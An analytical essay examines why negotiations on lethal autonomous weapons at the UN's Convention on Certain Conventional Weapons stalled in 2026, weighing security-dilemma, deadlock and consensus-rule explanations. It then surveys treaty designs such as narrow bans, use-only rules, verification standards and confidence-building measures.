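Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states. She uses the list to study how agreements begin, and argues that suspicion does not always prevent them. In her account, a state that is sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If political upheaval in the rival country makes the state less sure, the possible gains become worth the risk, provided that monitoring is intensive. She calls this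 "risking" and gives the INF Treaty as an example, because American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

In the other route, "hedging", states that have been relying on one another's informal restraint become less confident in it, so they put it in writing and add some light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

Risking would be difficult for autonomous weapons because it depends on intensive monitoring that nobody yet knows how to provide. Hedging needs less monitoring and could suit countries that do not expect one another to build the weapons. It would do little for Finland or Poland, which mainly worry about a neighbour they do not expect to hold back.

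## Who has blocked rules on autonomous weapons, and why

Russia did more than any other state to stop negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026, and the United States helped to weaken the texts. Israel also opposed binding rules, India preferred further discussion, and China avoided committing itself. Governments that resist limits because they fear their rivals should be willing to accept them once those rivals are also bound and their compliance is checked. None of these five offered to accept limits on those terms in the main debate before the November conference.

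### From first talks to a shared draft

In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. At the end of 2016 they set up their expert group, the GGE. In 2019 states agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026) quotes one that keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

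In 2023 the GGE received a more specific task, which according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as governments that did not. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating. A year later Brazil spoke for 47 countries, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties.

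Support in the UN General Assembly has been much wider. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and India voted against. By 2025 the United States was also voting against. The 2026 resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia cannot block these resolutions alone because they need only a majority, but they are not binding, so it does not have to change anything when they pass.

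Counts of support for a treaty vary. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one, wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument. Halfway through the November conference it counted 98, including states that were only open to negotiating a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

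### The February summit

The first setback of 2026 came on 5 February, when neither the United States nor China signed a declaration of 20 principles at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. The number later rose to 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Both the United States and China had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and the United States had also endorsed the second in 2024.

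Fear of being exploited can hardly explain this refusal. The declaration was not binding, so a government that signed it could still have responded to a rival's cheating as it liked. The pledge to share information about national oversight applied only "where consistent with national security". Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European concern that the United States might annex Greenland, which is unrelated to autonomous weapons.

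### The September report

The GGE was more successful, adopting a report by consensus on 4 September after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. States agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems and on the need for human judgement and control to comply with the laws of war. They also agreed on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

Many governments complained about what the report left out. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any significant change to a weapon's mission or targets.

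The loss of the traceability requirement reveals the most about the security dilemma. A traceable weapon leaves records that investigators can use to reconstruct an attack, much as Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes would. A government worried about secret cheating would have reason to keep the requirement, unless it was more afraid of exposing its own records.

The report was still only advice to the CCW's review conference in November, which had to decide what the GGE should do next. Several proposals were already circulating:

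- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year.
- France said the new mandate could be for negotiations but would accept whatever won consensus. Germany wanted further work on a "meaningful instrument", and Britain asked for a mandate with broad support. Neither insisted on negotiations.
- Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the issue, wanted a mandate that was ambitious enough to make progress but balanced enough to attract broad support.
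- The United States wanted several more years of work, with more meetings each year and subgroups of legal and technical experts. By November it was seeking a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement, according to Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026).

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had also written a paper setting out the options. One was to let the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) continue its discussions as before, but Brazil and Ireland ruled out that option.

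### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights. Russia blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The phrase stayed in the negotiating text until the last few hours.

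The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. His account of the changing text was as follows:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate, by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
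| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to become one, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
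| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

By two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had already dropped their demand that it be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

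A mandate to "negotiate" a text, rather than "elaborate" one, would have committed Russia to the idea that the talks should end in an agreement. In September, Russia had asked for the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

### What each government said

Russia made the fullest case against new rules. It told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further limits. It accepted that humans should control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. In October Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, criticised "radically minded" states that want an immediate ban. Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that Washington rejects such limits.

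The United States sounded more constructive. In September it praised the GGE's report and asked for more work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information about how they follow the law, partly to build confidence. But The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists it with Russia and Israel as an opponent of binding rules.

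Israel said little in September beyond stressing that the GGE's report did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. India asked for enough time to continue deliberations and warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities", which could refer to its disputes with Pakistan and China.

China welcomed the GGE's report, supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW, and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the rules should be binding.

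Ukraine did not speak in that debate, although it has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine is fighting for survival against Russia, which has a larger army and rejects new limits, so it has little reason to restrain itself alone. We cannot tell from this whether Ukraine would accept limits that Russia also kept.

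### China's distinction between use and development

China has been more willing than the United States or Russia to discuss a ban, but the ban it described would be narrow. In April 2018 it told the GGE that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that the ban would not cover their development.

China also defined the weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China would give up very little under a ban on such weapons. A Kargu-2 that selected its own targets but that a human could still abort would fall outside the definition.

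China may hold this position as a hedge, because a ban on use alone would let it develop the weapons and be ready to respond if the United States broke the ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was similar, in that it banned the use of poison gas but let states keep stockpiles. However, a government that wanted autonomous weapons anyway would also favour such a ban. China's rivals could not easily tell which motive China had, and an army that already had the software could break the ban within hours.

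### American policy and the talks with China

American policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review for urgent military need.

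The waiver could help a government that had to match a rival quickly. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, conceded in 2016 that such a need could arise. His concession is ten years old, but it is much better evidence of a security dilemma than anything American diplomats said in Geneva.

The United States has also discussed human control directly with China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The agreement did not cover other weapons.

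Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

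If Bessent was right, the two strongest military powers may be willing to accept some restraint as long as it is mutual. That would support the security dilemma as an explanation. But "involved" is as open to interpretation as "control", so neither army might have to change much, and no one announced a way to check compliance.

### What the three explanations predict

The security dilemma, deadlock and the CCW's consensus rule could each explain why there is no treaty. Each explanation predicts something different about what the governments that resist a treaty (the holdouts) will say and do.

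| | Demands for verification | Conditional offers | Reaction to weaker rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security dilemma** | Likely, if the state thinks that checks could work | "We will accept limits if our rivals do" | Little enthusiasm, since weak rules do not restrain rivals |
| **Deadlock** | None, or demands that the state expects others to refuse | None that it means to honour | Acceptance once the rules restrict nothing it wants |
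| **Consensus rule** | No prediction | No prediction | The text weakens until the last objector agrees |

None of the holdouts asked for verification in the September debate. In the United Nations transcript, France lists "verification measures" among the contents of the GGE's report, but the transcript was generated automatically, partly from interpreters' English. No other delegation mentioned such measures, and the chair's summary of the report did not include them.

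If a government opposes rules without raising verification, that is only moderate evidence that it isn't acting out of fear. The CCW has never relied much on inspections, so its diplomats may not think of asking for them. A frightened government may also have concluded that nobody can verify what a drone's software does. Asking for inspections would not have proved that a government was sincere either, since the United States sometimes asked the Soviet Union for inspections that it did not want itself.

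Russia's refusal to negotiate is stronger evidence that it did not want mutual limits. Any agreement would have needed consensus, so Russia could have joined the talks, demanded strict checks on American weapons and vetoed any agreement that lacked them. A government that wanted mutual limits but feared cheating would have had little to lose by trying.

A rough calculation with guessed figures shows how much this might matter. Suppose an observer initially considers fear and deadlock equally likely explanations of Russia's conduct, and thinks a frightened government would stay silent about verification 60% of the time and a government in deadlock 95% of the time. Russia's silence then raises the probability of deadlock from 50% to 61%. If a frightened government would refuse even to negotiate 20% of the time, and one in deadlock 60%, Russia's refusal raises the probability further, to 83%.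 If the frightened government would refuse 40% of the time instead, the refusal still raises the probability, but only to 70%.

### Scoring the holdouts

| State | Request for verification or mutual limits | Other evidence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | None | Saw advantages in the weapons and refused to negotiate despite having a veto | Deadlock |
| United States | None in Geneva, though it proposed voluntary exchanges and discussed human control with China | Preferred non-binding rules, but a senior official once feared having to match a rival | Mixed |
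| Israel | None | Opposed binding rules | Probably deadlock, on thin evidence |
| India | None | Cited different security realities and wanted to protect research | Unclear |
| China | None in Geneva, though it discussed human control with the United States | Would ban use but not development | Unclear |
| Ukraine | None | At war with a state that rejects new limits | Untested |

The American record is hard to classify because American policy changed. The United States voted for the First Committee's resolution in 2023 and against its successor in 2025. It endorsed the first two REAIM documents but not the third. A new administration with less interest in international agreements explains the change better than fear of China and Russia, which were already developing military AI in 2023.

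India could have made a conditional offer more easily than most countries, because Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. In November, Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. If India feared only Pakistan, it could have offered to accept limits that Pakistan also accepted. But India also has to consider China, whose proposed ban would let China keep building the weapons. India's caution is therefore compatible with a security dilemma, even though India never asked for mutual limits.

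The quieter governments are hard to classify because Russia's objections spared them from having to choose. If Russia had accepted a binding protocol on Saturday morning, China, India and Israel would each have had to agree to it or veto it themselves.

Even Russia's score is uncertain. Fearon read the American refusals of the 1950s as holding out for better terms, and Russia might be doing the same. It might drop its objections in exchange for something unrelated, such as concessions over Ukraine. But Russia has not named any terms on which it would accept binding rules, and a government holding out for a better deal would eventually have to say what it wanted.

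### Does existing law suffice?

Russia, the United States and Israel oppose negotiations on the grounds that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to InternetUA's *Автономна зброя на фронті* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The argument has some merit, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whether by a soldier or a machine, and a treaty that merely repeated this would add little.

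Most governments at the conference replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. For example, the law requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but does not specify how long an operator must look at a target before approving an attack.

The argument from existing law also fails to explain Russia's refusal in November. If the law already covers everything, writing down what it requires should be harmless. Supporters of a treaty had offered almost exactly that by Friday afternoon, in a text that referred to specifying and codifying existing law. Russia more likely refused because detailed rules would have reduced its freedom to decide for itself what human control means than because it worried that negotiators would go further, since it could have vetoed any text that did.

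### Claims of military benefit

Russia claims that autonomous weapons limit harm. A government that believed this would oppose a ban even if all its rivals accepted one, so the claim fits deadlock better than fear of its rivals. The claim could also be a respectable way of saying that the weapons help to win wars. ABC News reports that advocacy groups accuse Russia of obstructing the talks, and says that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

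Military benefit alone does not imply deadlock, however, since states in a prisoner's dilemma also gain from arming. Russia's claim would be evidence of deadlock only if Russia expected to be better off with autonomous weapons on both sides than on neither, and it has not directly said whether it does. In Ukraine, Russia has faced an enemy that is good at building drones. That might make a world without autonomous drones more attractive to Russia, but it has not acted as though it thinks so.

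### Fear or incompatible goals?

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who supports rules, gave the clearest official statement of the security dilemma. He told Reuters at the REAIM summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. He added that Russia and China were moving quickly, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use.

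His description fits a stag hunt at least as well, because he did not say that the Netherlands would arm even if its adversaries held back. He was also describing the position of a country that supports rules, since the Netherlands founded the REAIM summits with South Korea and chaired the GGE. His remark is therefore good evidence that supporters of rules fear being left behind, but weak evidence about why Russia or the United States refuses them.

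In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that the explanation is conflicting aims, not fear. He writes that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to overturn it. In his view, Russia and China are building up their militaries to serve that aim, so they have no reason to accept meaningful limits. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best between friendly countries, which need it least.

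Russia's conduct in November fits this argument for deadlock, but the conduct of the other powers fits it less well. If the United States wanted stability and China did not, we would expect the United States to seek limits on autonomous weapons and China to resist them. In Geneva, the United States worked alongside Russia to weaken the text, while China at least said that it supported new rules. Trachtenberg was writing about nuclear weapons, and the United States might want stability in general but still see autonomous weapons as an American advantage. In that case, American preferences would be an obstacle as well as Russian and Chinese ones.

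Trachtenberg also quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other" to argue that political conflict causes armament, rather than the reverse. But mistrust also drives the security dilemma, and two states can mistrust each other even if neither wants to change the status quo.

### What the consensus rule explains

The consensus rule explains how one government could block the others and why the text kept getting weaker as the deadline passed, but not why Russia objected. Agreement is still possible under the rule, since the GGE adopted its September report by consensus and the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers the same way in 1995.

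States can also get around the consensus rule, at least for starting negotiations. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties agree, at least 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign says that by August 2026, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Panama raised the Article 8 option in September, but supporters kept making concessions to Russia at the November conference. A conference convened by majority might still have to adopt its protocol by consensus.

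Supporters also wanted to keep Russia and the United States in the talks because rules might not work without them. South Korea wanted every major state involved, and South Africa warned against moving the issue to another forum. Singapore said that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building and using the weapons stayed outside it. A government that thinks this way may accept limits only if the major powers do. The security dilemma would produce this conditional preference, but the states that expressed it most clearly in Geneva were not the ones blocking the rules.

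## Treaty designs that reduce the incentive to defect

Negotiators can choose what a treaty on autonomous weapons limits, when it becomes binding and what its members must show one another. Those choices matter to governments that would accept limits if their rivals did too, although negotiators cannot make Russia want limits.

### Lessons from earlier attempts

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they consider it, which depends on whether it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or threatens stability. A limit is workable if it is clear, armies can follow it in combat, rivals can check that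 they do, and few states have to agree to it.

Whether states kept to arms control agreements depended mostly on the military value of the weapon and little on whether the agreement was legally binding. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. If legal status does make little difference, the dispute in Geneva over whether an agreement on autonomous weapons should be binding mattered less than what it would contain.

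Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these factors because they are useful, many countries can build them, and outsiders cannot see the software. The factors are only a rough guide, however. Nobody has an independent measure of a weapon's horribleness, and analysts can easily conclude that a weapon had little value just because states gave it up.

The political scientist Frank Sauer is more hopeful about writing rules. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he argues that because almost any weapon could have autonomous functions, diplomats should oblige states to keep human control over the use of force instead of trying to define a class of weapons and count them. The requirements would depend on the situation. A frigate's crew could briefly let a gun fire by itself at incoming missiles over open sea, but a tank's crew in a city would have to approve every shell.

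Sauer proposes that states first agree on the principle of human control, then jointly study particular weapons and combat situations, and finally write standards for the design of controls and the procedures for using them. The CCW's expert group roughly completed the first step in September 2026. Sauer thinks the great powers have a selfish reason to continue, because people can stop an error that connected machines would spread. In a RAND Corporation war game, players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the machines escalated the conflict without anyone intending it.

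Sauer argued that states could write workable rules, but he did not expect a breakthrough under Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin, and thought the CCW would probably produce only a declaration or a list of good practices. His proposal conflicts with Scharre and Lamberth's finding that simple rules last longest. They found that complicated rules worked mainly in peacetime and between two parties, whereas his would have to work in wartime and among many states.

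### Narrow bans on clear categories

A narrow ban can reduce arguments about what counts as a violation, and it costs armies less than a general ban.

Machine control of nuclear launch is the easiest candidate for a ban. A government would gain little from being the only one to let software launch its missiles, and it would share the disaster if the software made a mistake. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, automating alone at 2, mutual automation at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0.5. It would then prefer restraint if it were more than 20% confident that its rival would hold back too, compared with 67% in the first stag hunt example. Sauer found almost nobody who wanted to automate the decision, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep it. But because so few want to automate it, a ban would change little, and rivals could not observe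 whether anyone was breaking it.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would affect far more weapons. It would address the Red Cross's main concern and still allow anti-missile guns on ships, as well as drones that attack radars. Sauer considers the type of target more important than whether engineers call a system automatic or autonomous.

A ban that lets a drone like the Kargu-2 choose vehicles but not people is difficult to apply, because tanks have crews and soldiers often stand next to lorries. It is also a rule about which targets are allowed, and Scharre and Lamberth found that such rules usually collapsed in war. Soldiers on foot have been among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine, so states that accepted the ban would give up a considerable military advantage.

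Negotiators can also define a category too precisely. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but not gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited this loophole in the First World War. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend banning a purpose rather than a technical feature. Banning a purpose closes loopholes but makes violations harder to prove, because the accuser has to show what the designers intended.

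### Rules on use instead of possession

If a treaty bans only the use of a weapon, each state can keep some in reserve. A rival that cheats then gains less, and the threat of retaliation with the same weapon may deter it from cheating.

Poison gas is the best precedent. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on the condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. In the Second World War, the main European belligerents had large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of reprisal rather than respect for the law, noting that Germany used gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. Italy, in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, in China, also used gas against opponents that could not respond with it.

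Fear of reprisal was probably not the only reason Germany and the Allies refrained from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Many commanders disliked gas because it drifts with the wind and forces the attacker's own troops to wear masks. Germany had nerve agents and apparently suspected, wrongly, that the Allies did too. Accurate information about Allied stocks might have made Germany more willing to use gas.

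Restraint in bombing broke down more easily. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake at night, and Britain responded. With autonomous weapons, an army might retaliate for a violation that never happened, because it often could not tell whether a person had chosen the target. If each side had a 3% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other had broken the rule, and abandoned restraint as a result, restraint would have only a 23% chance of surviving a two-year war, even if neither side broke the rule first.

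Soldiers must also be able to obey the rule without losing the fight. Between the world wars, states agreed that submarines should normally get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to gunfire, and the rule collapsed. A requirement for human approval could collapse in the same way if jamming blocked the approval and every drone waiting for it was lost.

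The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is also mainly a rule on use. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their possession. Armies may still use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily. The ban has worked well so far, and it shows that states can outlaw a weapon before it becomes common. But it offers little evidence on whether reciprocity can restrain states when a weapon is tempting, because, as Sauer points out, blinding lasers were an exotic niche that armies could give up without losing much.

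### Obligations that start when named rivals join

A government that fears being the only one to hold back could sign a treaty that binds it only once particular rivals have joined. India, for example, might name China and Pakistan. Until both joined, India could continue to build autonomous weapons, so the treaty would not force it to restrain itself alone.

Any state that prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming has a reason to sign on these terms, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Refusing would therefore be some evidence of deadlock, though the state might be holding out for better terms. The condition protects a state only from rivals that stay outside the treaty, so the treaty would still need a way to detect cheating by members.

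The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone used a flexible version of this idea. It was to take effect only once every state in the region and several outside powers had joined, but each state could waive that condition for itself, and most did. Brazil and Chile ratified early but kept the condition until 1994, the year their neighbour Argentina joined.

Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Even a short list can be a serious obstacle. If five states must join and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so, the treaty has about a 17% chance of taking effect. In practice, their decisions would depend on one another. If India waited for China, China for the United States and the United States for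 Russia, a Russian refusal would leave all four unbound.

Pairs of rivals could avoid this by accepting obligations only towards each other. That can work for a rule on use, since an army can follow different rules against different enemies. It works badly for a ban on possession, because India could also use weapons it kept to counter China in an attack on Pakistan.

### Checks that catch violations large enough to matter

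Rivals would probably never agree to a treaty that required inspectors to find every violation. American officials used a less demanding standard in the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration demanded "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily meaningful force.

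Gottemoeller (2020), who led the New START negotiations for the United States, describes in *The New START Verification Regime* how inspectors could count a missile's warheads without learning how they worked. Inspectors chose a missile at random and counted the objects on its front end under a soft cover that hid their design. They used radiation detectors to confirm that any extra objects were not nuclear. Each missile also had a unique serial number, which helped the other side track it.

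Random inspections are much better at finding large violations than small ones. If a country hid extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten inspections a year would have a 65% chance of finding some in the first year and an 88% chance within two. If it cheated on only one missile in 500, the chance of finding it would be about 2% a year, but one missile would hardly change the military balance.

The same standard could apply to the number of armed drones. Suppose a country needs 6,000 extra drones to gain a decisive advantage and can build 500 a month in a secret factory, so the buildup would take a year. If its rival needs five months to respond, inspectors would have to detect the violation within seven months. But if the country already has enough supervised drones and can make them autonomous overnight, no realistic inspection system would detect the change in time.

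Negotiators could therefore limit hardware that takes time to build. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features such as size, range and payload, or banning all armed small drones whatever their software. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones because, as Gottemoeller explains, governments considered the access needed to tell them apart too sensitive. But armies would have to give up supervised drones that they value. An alternative that requires them to give up less is to let members build as many anti-drone defences as they like, so that a cheat would have to commit a larger violation to gain an advantage.

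Critics have long objected to the standard of military significance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued in the 1980s that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that verification had not deterred them. The foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warned that poor verification could create a false sense of security and lead governments to neglect other protection. The officials who judge violations may also be tempted to call them insignificant in order to save the treaty. NIPP (2025), an American defence research institute, complained that the State Department would not call Russia's violations of New START significant even after they had continued for years. Members could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance how many drones would count as significant.

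### Costly restraint as a signal

A peaceful government could try to earn trust by giving something up before its rival does. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that to be convincing, a concession must be large enough that a state planning to exploit trust would not make it, but small enough that a frightened, peaceful state still would.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two governments choose twice whether to cooperate. A benign government has stag hunt preferences, while a hostile one has prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second, so a small α means a small first concession.

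Each government gets 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A benign government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile government, those last two payoffs are reversed.

A hostile government that cooperates in the first round, to look benign, gives up α whatever the other side does. In return, it has a chance t of exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2. It will not bother to pretend if

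α ≥ 2t.

A benign government that cooperates in the first round loses α if the other is hostile and gains α if the other is benign. It also has a chance t of mutual cooperation in the second round, worth 2. It will take the risk if

α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

For t below one half, a concession therefore separates benign governments from hostile ones when α is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest convincing concession (α) | Largest concession a benign state will risk (α) |
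|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Kydd's most hopeful result is that a suitable concession exists however low the initial trust. But at 10% trust, the range of suitable concessions is so narrow that a government could easily choose one outside it, especially since it does not know exactly how much its rival trusts it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. Concessions did become more convincing as they became more costly. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when initial trust was 33%, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with intermediate stakes. The researchers had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. Governments have more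 time and expertise than students, but also much more to lose.

In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have given up those tanks. Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 was a weaker signal of peaceful intent, because the United States gave up little military power.

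An army that promised to delete the software from its autonomous weapons would give up almost nothing, because it could reinstall the software within hours. Scrapping the launchers for a large drone swarm would be more convincing, since they take time to replace and an aggressor would need them. But a small country that relies on such swarms for its defence might not be able to scrap its launchers safely.

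### Exchanges, hotlines and rules for encounters

Governments can reduce accidents and suspicion without giving up any weapons. They could explain how they review the legality of new weapons, compare testing methods, and tell one another about exercises.

An agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986 is a useful precedent for sharing information about autonomous weapons. European countries, the United States and Canada exchanged information about military exercises and invited observers to some of them. If an army announced an exercise with an autonomous swarm in advance, its neighbour would be less likely to mistake it for preparation for an attack. Governments would probably share their testing methods rather than their failure rates, because detailed test results could show an enemy how to defeat the swarm.

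Hotlines can help leaders explain an accident, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in 2026 could face the same problem. Even a prompt call might come after two swarms had destroyed each other, but it could still keep the clash from becoming a war.

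Rules for encounters have to work before the two sides have time to talk. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required warships to avoid collisions, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulating attacks on the other side's ships. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships, and signals that an armed system could give before using force. For example, two navies could agree that their drones will stop 500 metres apart and not aim weapons at each other. Each navy could check compliance by watching the other's drones, so neither would have to reveal its code.

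Both sides usually benefit from avoiding an accidental clash, so they have little reason to break such rules in peacetime. But a government that wants to frighten its rival may find dangerous manoeuvres useful, and a software update could change a drone's behaviour at any time. These measures may be the easiest to agree on because they restrict so little. None of them would prevent states from building autonomous weapons or using them in a war.

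### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of binding rules could give up on consensus and write their own treaty outside the CCW, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), although it adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Sauer thought another forum might eventually have to take over.

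Such a treaty is meant to make the weapons disreputable even in countries that did not join. Scharre and Lamberth think the mine ban probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible. They also suggest that the drafters of both treaties put the exceptions in the definitions because they understood the moral force of a complete ban. Although the United States had not joined the cluster munitions ban, Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because political opposition made export approval difficult.

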